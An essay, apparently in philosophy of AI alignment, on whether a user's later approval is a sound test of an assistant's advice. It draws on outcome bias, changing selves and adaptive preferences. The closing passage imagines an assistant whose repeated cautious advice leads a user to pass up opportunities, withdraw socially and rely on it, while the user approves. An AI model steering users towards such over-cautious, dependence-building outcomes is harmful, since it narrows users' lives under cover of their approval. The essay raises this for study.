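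In the last experiment, which is the closest to choosing an adviser, 111 students imagined that another student was picking decks of cards for them both, and that each of them would win $20 if a red card was drawn. They then said whether they would let that student make further choices for them. In one version, the student started with a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. After two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the student who lost had the better reason to switch, because a black card from the unknown deck suggests that it contains fewer red ones.

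*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after success and 0.68 after failure. Unlike the original students, most of them thought that the outcome should count, but even the 44 who thought it should not gave higher ratings after success (1.71, compared with 0.96 after failure). The effect on judgments of decision quality therefore looks solid, at least for this case. It may not extend to every kind of blame, since *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical people think a decision was.

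Like these participants, users who judge an assistant are judging someone else's contribution. But they usually know less about what the adviser knew, so it is partly reasonable for them to trust an assistant less after a bad result. People may also react differently to machines. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical runs of successes and failures and attributed them to an AI, a human or a random device. Past success changed people's beliefs most when they thought the forecaster was human.

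Luck hardly mattered in the study of television shoppers, because the outcome showed whether the chatbot had told the truth, but it matters a great deal when an honest assistant has to recommend one risk over another.

### Expected approval

Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who held that a decision is a bet and that we should judge it by the stakes and the odds. The same idea suggests a way to repair the criterion of later approval, which is to have the assistant maximize *expected* approval. This is the average strength of approval across the possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability given what the assistant knew.

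Suppose a patient has to choose between two treatments. The first has a 90% chance of a result they would rate +10 and a 10% chance of one they would rate −30. The second is certain to produce a result they would rate +4.

Risky treatment: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 9 − 3 = 6

Safe treatment: 1 × 4 = 4

The assistant should recommend the risky treatment, and one patient in ten will condemn it for doing so. Under the original criterion, the assistant acted wrongly towards that patient and rightly towards the other nine, although it gave all ten the same advice for the same reasons. Under the repaired criterion, it acted rightly towards all ten. The recommendation would change only if the chance of the bad result rose above 15%, the point at which the two treatments score the same.

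The developer has to consider how strongly patients approve. If it only counts how many approve, the safe treatment wins by 100% to 90%, and an assistant trained on that count will learn to be too cautious. Counting can also hide bad advice. Suppose the assistant claimed a 90% chance of success, but the studies it should have consulted put the chance at 80%. The risky treatment then scores only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so the assistant should have recommended the safe one, even though four in five patients will still be pleased with the advice. The calculation therefore has to use what the assistant could reasonably have found out, or a careless assistant could use its own ignorance as an excuse.

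For training, a developer may not need to remove luck from each rating. Over thousands of patients, the good and bad results average out, and the mean rating approaches the expected one. Bias doesn't average out. If the unlucky patients blame the assistant twice as strongly as their results warrant and give −60, the risky treatment averages 3 and the developer's data favor the safe one. Judging a single piece of advice is harder, because a reviewer has to reconstruct the odds at the time and ignore the result. Baron and Hershey's participants could not ignore the result even when they were given the odds.

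Judging choices by expected approval also doesn't correct for the attachments they create. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, and she knows she shouldn't have one. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. If she does, she will love the child so much that she can't bear the thought of life without them. An assistant that maximized expected approval would advise Mary to have the baby, even if it knew the odds exactly.

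## Which self judges when values change

Averaging approval over the possible outcomes deals with luck, but it assumes that the user would judge every outcome by the same values. The user with the job offer would not. Suppose the present self and both possible later selves could rate each life from 0 to 10:

| Who gives the rating | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 5 | 6 |
| Later self who went | 8 | 3 |
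| Later self who stayed | 4 | 7 |

The user now slightly prefers to stay. If they go, they will be glad they went, by 8 to 3, and if they stay, they will be glad they stayed, by 7 to 4. The choice is self-ratifying, because each option produces a person who will approve of it. By the criterion of later approval, an assistant therefore acts rightly whichever option it recommends. More information wouldn't help, since the assistant in this example already knows what each later self will think.

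Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a similar choice between teaching philosophy in Oxford and playing the fiddle in Sweden, where you would come to prefer whichever life you led. Deferring to the preferences you end up with doesn't help, he explains, because the better life would then depend on which one you chose. You would have to know what you were going to do before you could work out what you should do, and by then you would have nothing left to deliberate about. An assistant could try to predict the user's choice, but if the user listens to it, the prediction depends on advice it hasn't yet chosen.

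Picking the higher score, 8 over 7, would be an unreliable way to break the tie, because life abroad may just make people more generous with their ratings. If the self who went took two points off both lives, they would still prefer going by five points, 6 to 1, but staying would now win by 7 to 6.

### When neither later self approves

Now suppose each later self idealizes the life they didn't choose. The self who went rates going 4 and staying 6, while the self who stayed rates staying 5 and going 7. Whatever the assistant recommends, a user who follows the advice will wish they hadn't. If they judge the advice by the life it led to, no recommendation can be right, even though the user has to either go or stay.

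Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) discusses a self-condemning choice in which a person will prefer to be single if they marry and to be married if they stay single. His 2007 paper adds the reason that marriage gives the person perfectionist ideas about marriage, which their own marriage fails to meet, while single life leaves their standards lower. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes a woman who could write a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would wish she hadn't written it, but if she didn't write it she would wish she had.

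One option in such cases can still be better than the other. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a cafeteria offers two menus. The first has a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, followed by lemon sorbet. The second has a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less, followed by dark chocolate ice cream. You should obviously take the first menu, since you will love your dessert. But you will then wish you had been given the ice cream, whereas on the second menu you will prefer the dessert you got. If approving of something means preferring it to the alternative, judging the menus by later approval would lead you to choose the second, even though you would hate your dessert.

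### Judging each life by the person who lives it

Bykvist concludes that we should judge a life by how you would feel about it while leading it. The self who went rates going at 8 and the self who stayed rates staying at 7, so we should compare those two ratings. We should ignore the 3 and the 4 that these selves give to the lives they didn't lead. This differs considerably from later approval, which depends on comparing the life someone has with the one they could have had.

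He has a good reason to ignore those ratings. If a person abroad painfully regrets not staying, their rating of life abroad already reflects the pain, so subtracting more for regret would count the pain twice. If they feel no pain, it's hard to see how merely ranking another life higher makes their own life worse. A penalty for regret would also depend on which alternatives we included. We could make a happy life count as bad by adding a blissful life to the list, even one nobody could have led.

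Another possibility is to average every self's rating of each life. Going would then score (5 + 8 + 4) / 3, or about 5.7, and staying would score (6 + 3 + 7) / 3, or about 5.3. Bykvist asks why a self who never leads a life should have any say in how good it is. If you would love living abroad, the fact that you would have hated the idea had you stayed doesn't make your life there any worse.

Bykvist's view commits him to rejecting the seemingly obvious principle that if you would prefer one life to another whichever of them you led, the first must be better for you. The two menus suggest that he is right to reject it, since you would prefer the ice cream after either pill.

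He also assumes, for simplicity, that people keep the same attitudes throughout any given life. His grids therefore have no row for a present self who prefers to stay, and it is not obvious that we can leave this person out. Pettigrew objects that a related theory gives too little weight to what we value now. If you would accept any change in your values, however drastic, to get more of whatever you would then want, it's doubtful that you value anything very much.

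### Desires from other times

Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) raises the problem that a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with their concept of it at another. Most people think they should take some account of what they will want later. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (2020) gives the example of a fearless young hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff and doesn't care that a fall could leave him disabled and in pain. Parfit thought that future agony always gives you a reason to prevent it now, and that theories which base reasons on your present desires can't explain this. Sobel agrees that future agony always gives you this reason but thinks such theories can be repaired. On his view, if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help bring it about.

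Shemmer replies that this would commit people to serving later selves they find unappealing. Suppose you will one day lose all your intellectual interests and live only to accumulate money. You see nothing wrong with such a life, but it doesn't attract you at all. It seems strange that you should start saving now for that later self. Shemmer thinks that whether future reasons count in the present depends on how stable we are justified in keeping our attitudes towards the future.

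Past desires raise the same question in reverse. When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and his desire wasn't conditional on its lasting. He later lost the desire and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision on what you wanted ten years ago. Choo (2025) takes a similar view in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, using the example of Gary. At 21, Gary longs to live in Japan. He loses interest in his twenties, and his company posts him there at 30. According to Choo, Gary gains nothing from getting what he used to want.

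Pettigrew thinks past desires can count, at least when an earlier self made sacrifices. A young woman may give weight to her dead grandmother's wish that she go to university, because the grandmother gave up a great deal for her education. If the user with the job offer spent their twenties learning the language in order to live abroad, perhaps they owe that earlier self's wish similar weight.

Parfit's remark about poetry suggests that an assistant could usefully ask whether a desire is conditional on the user continuing to have it. A user may want to live near a café only for as long as they enjoy it, so they lose little if the move ends the enjoyment. Ideals aren't conditional in this way. A user who believes that children should look after their parents wants to do so even in a future where they have stopped caring about it. If a later self no longer holds the ideal, their approval doesn't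 answer the present self's objection to becoming that person.

Parfit's best-known case of such an objection concerns a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke. Because he expects to lose his ideals, he asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever tells her to revoke it. Years later he tells her to, and Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally the person who received a promise can release you from it, but Parfit thinks the older man is, in an ethically important sense, no longer the person she promised. This fits *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), which questions the belief that any future person must simply be either us or someone else.

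By the criterion of later approval, the wife acts wrongly, because the husband she lives with will resent her refusal. Many people will side with Parfit, perhaps partly because they approve of giving land to peasants. Suppose the young man had been a committed landlord who made his wife promise to stop him if he ever became generous. Fewer people would want her to keep that promise. Parfit's case shows that the later self doesn't always have the final say, but it gives less support to the idea that the earlier self does. In the choice between a job abroad and a life near family, neither set of values is so obviously better morally.

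### Values the user doesn't yet understand

So far the example has assumed that someone knows all six ratings. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people facing some of life's largest decisions cannot know them. She calls an experience transformative when it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes what you value. Her most famous example is the choice to become a vampire. All your vampire friends recommend it, but they are no longer human, so their recommendation can't tell you what it would be like for you.

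Similarly, an assistant might know that most people who took such jobs rate their lives abroad at about 8. That is evidence of how the user would later rate that life, but it doesn't let the user understand what living it would be like. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life and the new self would be like. A user who decides this way isn't relying on a forecast of approval.

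Some of these changes are gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, doesn't transform anyone, but after decades together a couple may have changed in ways they could not have imagined. A move abroad probably changes people in much the same way, so there may be no particular day on which the present self becomes the later one.

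Agnes Callard's work on aspiration concerns people who set out to change. Someone who takes a music appreciation class because they want to love classical music doesn't love it yet, so they can't fully explain why it is worth loving. Callard thinks they can still act rationally. They know that their grasp of the value is incomplete, and they work towards a later self who will understand it better. The later self's approval then has more authority than it otherwise would, because the earlier self was already looking to that person as a guide. The judgment of the self who went abroad has this added authority if the user has been trying for years to become more independent, but not if they would only come to value independence once they were there.

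Many people aspire to more than one thing, though, and the user may also want to become a more attentive son or daughter. Pettigrew doubts that a wish to have different values should automatically take priority over the values a person already has. Someone who enjoys reality television but would rather enjoy Handel could learn to like Handel, or could decide that the wish was snobbery and drop it. Wishes about what to value can change too.

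### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times and have to share one life. Pettigrew's short article of the same title gives emigration as an example of the decisions he has in mind. The self who exists now makes the decision, but does so on behalf of the group, as a chief executive decides for a company. For each option, that self takes the ratings given by the selves who would exist if they chose it and forms a weighted average:

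Score of an option = the sum, over those selves, of weight × that self's rating of the option

The weights add up to 1. If the present self is unsure how things will turn out, they average the scores over the possible outcomes, as with expected approval. Pettigrew and Bykvist both ignore what a later self thinks of the life they didn't lead, but only Pettigrew includes the present self.

With a weight of 0.6 on the present self and 0.4 on the later self, the method favors staying:

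Going: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2

Staying: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4

Reversing the weights favors going:

Going: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8

Staying: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.6

At equal weights both options score 6.5. The advice therefore depends entirely on whether the later self counts for more than half.

Pettigrew finds few strict rules about how to set the weights. He offers considerations that a person might find reasonable, most of them from Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. One self can be connected to another by having made sacrifices for it, sharing memories and beliefs with it, or having similar values.

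Giving less weight to selves whose values differ more from the present self's makes the method more conservative. In the example, the self who went rates each life three points differently from the present self, while the self who stayed differs by only one point. If the user gives the self who stayed a weight of 0.6 but gives the self who went only 0.5, the score for going falls from 6.8 to 6.5 and staying wins with 6.6.

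Pettigrew considers this an advantage. Without such a discount, a later self with extreme enough values could outweigh all the others, and the method could favor a choice just because it would make the person extremely enthusiastic about it afterward. He imagines someone who rates a career in the police at 2 and one in conservation at 6, but who would rate police work at 18 after joining. Any weight above a quarter on the later self would make joining the police the better choice. Awkwardly, the discount also means that the more the user would come to love life abroad, the less weight the method gives to the later self who loves it.

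The weights are also a problem if an assistant is to apply the method. An assistant that sets them for the user decides how much the user should care about the person they might become. It would do better to explain that the answer changes at a weight of one half and ask the user which side of that theirs is on. Pettigrew has since proposed using the method to judge nudges, which raise the further question of what to do when the adviser also causes the change in values.

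### Whether the scores are comparable

Bykvist's comparison and Pettigrew's average both require a point from one self to represent the same amount of value as a point from another. Economists have a standard way to define these points for one person. We ask a self which gamble between the best and worst lives they can imagine would be exactly as good as the life they have. If they choose an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst, we score their life 8 out of 10.

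This doesn't yet connect two people's scales. Pettigrew thinks that even in simple cases it would be wrong to connect them by assuming that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and everyone's best is equally good. If a man keeps imagining more horrible ways to live, the bottom of his scale drops and his score for a lemon ice cream rises, although he likes it no more than before. The user might also imagine a wider range of lives after five years abroad than after five years at home.

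The economist John Harsanyi suggested that one person could imagine being each of the others and say whose situation they would prefer. Within a single life, the user would have to imagine being other versions of themselves. According to Paul, people facing a transformative experience can't do this, though it might sound easier than imagining being someone else. Pettigrew rejects the standard solutions and defends a related one that matches intervals on the different selves' scales.

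Bykvist is less worried. He points out that we often say one person loves their partner more than another loves theirs, and that we seem to understand each other when we do. Some comparisons don't need a common unit. If the user would hate their life abroad and like their life at home, staying is better for them, however generously each self scores its life.

When a user would like both lives, we need something that both selves care about equally, such as avoiding a month of toothache, to fix the size of a point. We also need a shared zero, because taking two points off every rating by the self who went reversed the result. Bykvist's idea of a life towards which someone feels neutral could provide that zero. This seems to allow rough comparisons, but probably not ones precise enough to tell 8 from 7. For this user, a careful assistant should say that the scores are too close to decide the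 matter.

### The date of the verdict

The 8 also depends on when the user gives the rating. Suppose the user who went rates life abroad 4 after a lonely first year, 8 after five years and 6 after twenty, while the user who stayed rates staying 7 throughout. On Bykvist's comparison, going is better if we ask after five years, but staying is better if we ask after one or twenty.

A person's latest verdict may not be the most authoritative, even though they have seen the most by then. Parfit and James Griffin considered a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't send for one, even though this is what he wants in the only time he has left. Pettigrew suspects that the man's values haven't changed and that he is only tempted to act against them. Pettigrew contrasts him with an atheist who converts after standing for days in front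 of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. Most of us would think it fine for her to call a priest. If Pettigrew is right, whether a verdict expresses what the person really values matters more than how late it comes. Asking several times would help a developer distinguish a change in values from a temptation, though dying people usually can't be asked again.

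A late verdict can also misrepresent the years before it. Moreno discusses an example from Nagel, in which someone prefers an adventurous life when young and a quiet one when old. If they live adventurously and then quietly, they have what they want at every stage. Yet if we ask them only at the end, they may say that they wasted their youth. In a similar example from Pettigrew, a novelist called Chinara badly wants to have written a book while she is writing it, but stops caring once she has finished. On publication day she would be indifferent to the advice to write it, but it was still reasonable for her to spend those years working towards what she wanted most.

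Choo's theory implies a further limit on what late approval can do. He imagines a woman who sang karaoke as a student without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. If she did sing well, Choo thinks this is good for her at fifty, when she has the desire, and not during her student years. Approval of an old decision is also an attitude towards the past. On Choo's view, a user who is glad after five years that they went abroad may benefit in the fifth year from having gone, but their approval doesn't make the lonely first year any better for them. Other philosophers hold that people benefit from getting something only if they want it at the time, in which case the late approval adds nothing to the user's well-being.

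### Whether assistants can follow such changes

An assistant that gives weight to more than one self has to notice when the user's preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One of them enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she prefers direct frameworks. The conversation about her promotion doesn't mention the new preference. Models have to choose which of five replies suits the user now, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference.

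The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history. All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The outdated reply accounted for 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. Both differences are small, so the models' trouble with change adds to a larger difficulty in working out what users want at all.

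Li and colleagues also gave 200 questions to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 28.5% and 63.5%. Showing them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points compared with those conversations alone. The models could evidently use the information when the user stated it, but failed to infer it from the life event.

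It isn't clear that they should always infer it. To make the simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about their preferences before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events led to large changes in two to five of the six preferences the person had linked to the event. An assistant that assumed every new chief executive wanted brisk answers would therefore often be wrong. Asking the user would be more reliable, but the test is multiple-choice, so a model can't ask. The test also concerns changes that have already happened, mostly in how people like to be spoken to. To advise on the job abroad, an assistant would have to predict changes in what the user cares about most.

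An assistant that is slow to notice changes might also slow them down. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, explore this in a mathematical model from Google DeepMind. Each simulated person has a set of values, represented by a point in space, and an assistant that keeps a running average of that person's past values. At every step, experience pulls the person towards the values that suit their current surroundings, while the assistant pulls them back towards the average. If the surroundings change at a steady speed, the person ends up trailing behind by this many steps:

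Lag = (α + λ) / (λ · w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. With the default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. It would fall to 20 without the assistant's pull, or to 24 if the assistant updated five times as fast. In simulations of a sudden, extreme change in the surroundings, people whose assistants pulled weakly recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly remained badly adapted.

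The model involves no real users. It assumes that assistants pull people towards their past and that, at any time, some set of values best suits the surroundings, so it is unsurprising that a stronger pull does more harm. The formula is more useful for showing how much benefit faster updating would bring. Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul and Pettigrew to support letting people's values change, but Pettigrew also gives past selves some weight, and people sometimes want to be held to their old values. If the society around the Russian nobleman had become less sympathetic to socialism, an assistant that kept him close to his youthful ideals would lower his score in the model, even though he had asked his wife to do much the same.

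## Approval that comes from adapting to what one has

Suppose the user turned down the job abroad, partly on the assistant's advice, and no similar offer ever came. Five years later they say that they never really wanted to leave and are glad the assistant talked them out of it. They may have learned how much they love living near their family, but they may also have stopped wanting to leave because they no longer could. Preferences that people form by adjusting their wants to the options they have are called adaptive preferences. An assistant can earn later approval by helping people get more of what they want, but it will also earn approval if they come to want less.

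### The fox and the grapes

The best-known account is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asks why justice should be judged by whether people's wants are satisfied if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

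The fox would also approve of an assistant that had told him not to bother jumping. If he adapted completely to everything, he would approve of whatever any assistant did, and his approval could not help anyone decide how to treat him.

Elster contrasts the fox with someone who practices character planning, which means noticing that something is out of reach and deliberately working on one's own wants, as a Stoic might. Colburn (2011) sets out the contrast in detail in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. Elster thinks character planning is good for a person's autonomy, whereas the fox's preference changes "behind the back" of the fox. He adds that people who adapt unconsciously tend to give up more than their circumstances require. They also usually devalue what is out of reach, while planners tend to learn to value what they can have. A user who sees that no more offers are coming and joins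 the town choir is planning, while one who starts to sneer at everyone who lives abroad is more like the fox.

### Contentment in deprived lives

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to people who may never have wanted what they lack. In *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum reports one of his examples, a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Among widowers, 45.6% rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5% of widows did, and none chose "indifferent", although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, and that a policy based on satisfaction therefore overlooks them.

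These figures don't include medical examinations of the widows, so the claim that they were in worse health than they said relies on what was true of widows generally. More recent evidence also suggests that some Indians under-report illness. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023), wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although life expectancy and death rates suggest that poorer Indians are less healthy. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's own reports with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the reports substantially understated hypertension and lung disease. Not all of this is adaptation, though. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so many people with hypertension don't know they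 have it, and a test result would correct them. But a missing test result doesn't explain why a widow who feels weak every day would call her health good.

Nussbaum also describes severely malnourished women she met in Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government program arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and began to protect their food from flies. They told Nussbaum that the biggest change was that "we are cleaner now."

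The program improved these women's lives but made them less satisfied, so anyone who measured only their satisfaction might have counted it as a failure. Asking whether they approved of the program afterward works better, because Nussbaum reports that they were happy with the improvements and would not have gone back. But if the officials had never come, the women would apparently not have disapproved of that either, so this test would not have counted against neglecting them.

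Another of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children. Jayamma didn't protest, because she knew that this was how things were and would be. In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Begon points out that calling a preference adaptive can mean that it is a poor guide either to the person's well-being or to what justice requires. Jayamma may have been right that resentment would only have made her miserable, but that doesn't make her wages fair. A user's contentment may likewise be good evidence that their life is pleasant but poor evidence that the assistant treated them properly.

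### When adapting is reasonable

Nussbaum thinks Elster is too suspicious of adaptation. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea and are probably better off for it. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and short people who dream of basketball stardom usually find other ambitions. Most of them stop wanting these things without planning to, because they can't have them, and this is often good.

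The philosopher Donald Bruckner goes further and argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth acting on. He thinks this depends on the person's own appraisal of the preference. Suppose someone realizes that they came to love teaching only because they couldn't get a research post, but on reflection they still think teaching is worth loving. On Bruckner's view, this history gives them no reason to give up the preference. He doesn't require the person to be fully informed, a requirement that would bring back the difficulties with idealized judges. But he admits that the right kind of reflection is hard to specify, because people can also endorse irrational preferences.

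This is a sensible defense of the teacher. It is less useful for deciding which later verdicts to trust, because it checks one approval against another. A user whose standards have fallen may apply the same low standards when reflecting.

Calling a preference adaptive can also be a way to ignore what people say about their own lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse, though it can do either in combination with other things. Part of her evidence is that many disabled people say they value being disabled. Critics reply that these people have merely adapted. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes calls this tendency to dismiss their testimony a testimonial injustice, which is the wrong of giving someone's word too little credit.

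The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) explains Barnes's reasoning. On Nussbaum's account, an adaptive preference is worrying when it is a preference for something worse. But whether disability is worse is the question in dispute, so critics need independent evidence that it is before they can discount disabled people's reports that they are content. Barnes also observes that everyone's body limits their options. Men can't give birth, for example, but nobody concludes that a contented man is deceiving himself.

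The encyclopedia adds that any criteria for adaptive preferences should apply to disability just as they apply to marriage, parenthood or moving to another country. Someone who distrusts a wheelchair user's contentment should therefore be as ready to distrust an assistant's user who took a job abroad and calls it the best decision of their life.

Serene Khader, who works on adaptive preferences in international development, tries to use the concept without condescending to the people it describes. On her definition, roughly, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, if it developed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and if the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader doesn't infer that such people can't think for themselves. A woman who eats last may be accepting the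 best terms she can get from a family she depends on, and she may want more food as much as anyone would. Outsiders should therefore find out what she is trying to achieve and work out with her what to change.

### Reported quality of life after disability

How far people adapt is partly an empirical question, and disability is one of the most studied cases. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox*. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, far more than outsiders tend to expect. But the interviews don't show how much anyone had adapted, because that would require ratings from before the disability.

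Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, can supply those ratings. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used one from Germany and one from Britain. The German panel included 679 people who became disabled, and followed them for an average of about seven years before and seven years after. The British panel included 272 and followed them for less time. Their reported well-being fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little afterwards. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2008) also used British panel data but found more recovery. It estimated that people regain about 30% to 50% of the well-being they lose, and less if their disability is severe.

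The two analyses disagree about the amount, but both find that people typically don't return to where they started. Avram Hiller's 2023 review of the literature, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is consistent with this. Hiller finds strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives, but in most studies they rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do, and people with certain disabilities rate theirs much lower. He argues that discrimination doesn't explain the whole difference.

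Incomplete adaptation is a reason to take such reports more seriously. If people always returned to the same rating whatever happened to them, we could learn nothing about their circumstances from it. But ratings stay lower after a serious loss, so they evidently still reflect it.

The ratings don't show how the recovery happens, though. Newly disabled people may learn new skills, change their goals and the people they compare themselves with, or get used to unpleasant experiences. New skills can improve a life by almost any standard. Lowering one's goals improves a life if well-being consists in getting what one wants, but not necessarily if well-being depends on health, knowledge or friendship.

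It therefore helps to ask what people do as well as how satisfied they are. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who at 42 was mostly paralyzed and could swallow only puréed food. She ran her own psychotherapy practice, made art by mouth or computer, and took her blender out to dinner with friends. These activities show that she had work and company, without relying on what she said about her feelings.

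### Telling good adaptation from bad

A developer might want to discount a verdict like the fox's without discounting Panzarino's. To tell them apart, the developer could look at how a preference arose, whether it lasts when the person gets new options, or whether the person is living well.

Elster was bothered by preferences with a history of unconscious change. But Colburn shows that whether the change was conscious can't be what matters, because people form most of their preferences unconsciously, including the desire for food, and hunger is no threat to autonomy. Asking whether the person wanted to have the preference doesn't work either. In an example from Marilyn Friedman, a wife whose upbringing taught her that she should obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of this disobedient wish. If she succeeds, she will have the preferences she wanted to have,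 but only because of what her upbringing taught her to want.

Colburn instead looks for covert influence, meaning an explanation of a preference that would no longer hold if the person knew about it. The fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour while recognizing that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Colburn compares him to a cinema audience who want ice cream because the management has flashed advertisements too briefly for anyone to notice. This suggests checking a preference by telling people how it probably arose and seeing whether they keep it for reasons of their own.

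The check would catch the fox, but it could miss people who adapt knowingly. Jayamma knew that her wages would not change, and could have given that as her reason for accepting them. Colburn also mentions David Zimmerman's worry about people whose options have shrunk drastically and who deliberately rid themselves of every desire that makes them unhappy. The process isn't hidden from them, but the result is hardly a success. This isn't a flaw in Colburn's theory, because he set out to explain what undermines autonomy, and people can autonomously settle for a bad life. But someone's approval can pass the check without being a reliable sign that they are doing well.

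Another approach is to see whether the preference changes when the person's options do. Elster expects adaptive preferences to reverse when circumstances change, while preferences that come from learning usually last. If the user receives a second offer from abroad and leaves within the month, the contentment they professed for five years will look adaptive. A developer could observe this instead of guessing at the user's psychology.

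Some preferences that reverse when circumstances change are harmless. Elster's own example is people who prefer the city when they live in the city and the country when they live in the country, and they seem rather fortunate. But deep deprivation can produce preferences that persist when new options appear. A woman who has heard all her life that training is for men may turn down a free course. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos, as saying that when poor women watch women like themselves working as health workers, they start to believe that they could learn to do it too. For someone without that confidence, the course may not be a real option.

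This raises the question of how much encouragement people should get before their answer counts. Nussbaum knows that critics accuse feminists of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was proper. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds after the program, but a skeptic could say they had merely adapted to it. To answer the skeptic, we have to say why clean water and enough food are better than what the women had before.

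Nussbaum defends a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and being safe from violence. On her view, the malnourished women's acceptance was bad because people have a right to food and health, whereas nobody has a right to be a great opera singer. She thinks Elster needs the same idea to explain why it was good for people to keep wanting political equality before they could have it. Khader's appeal to basic flourishing plays a similar role.

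An independent standard of this kind sorts the examples better than history or new options do, but it doesn't need anyone's approval to do so. Two people might each lose a desire without noticing. One no longer wants to sing opera, and the other no longer wants enough to eat. Both are content and would refuse a chance to get back what they gave up. Since their histories and verdicts are the same, we need a view about the importance of food and opera to tell which of them is in trouble. Anyone who holds that view could pick out the hungry person without asking whether either approved of their life. If later approval counts only when the life it approves of is good enough by this standard, then the standard decides every case in which the two conflict.

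Approval still matters where the standard permits more than one kind of life. Nussbaum wants governments to make central goods available, not to force people to use them, so someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. Testimony can also help correct the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Nussbaum's early lists included the use of all five senses. Because she thinks people need every capability on the list to flourish, this implied that deaf and blind people could not. From about 2000 she reworded it to cover any combination of senses, in recognition of how well many disabled people live. What people report about their lives can be evidence of what well-being is, even if it doesn't settle whether they have it.

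### A user who is content with less

Suppose the user stayed at home and kept consulting the assistant. Over three years they asked it about an evening course, a promotion and a trip to see an old friend. Each time, the assistant gave accurate reasons for caution and the user passed up the opportunity. They now work from a spare room, see few people besides their parents, and talk to the assistant most evenings. When a researcher asks about the advice, they say that it was right every time and that they have all they need.

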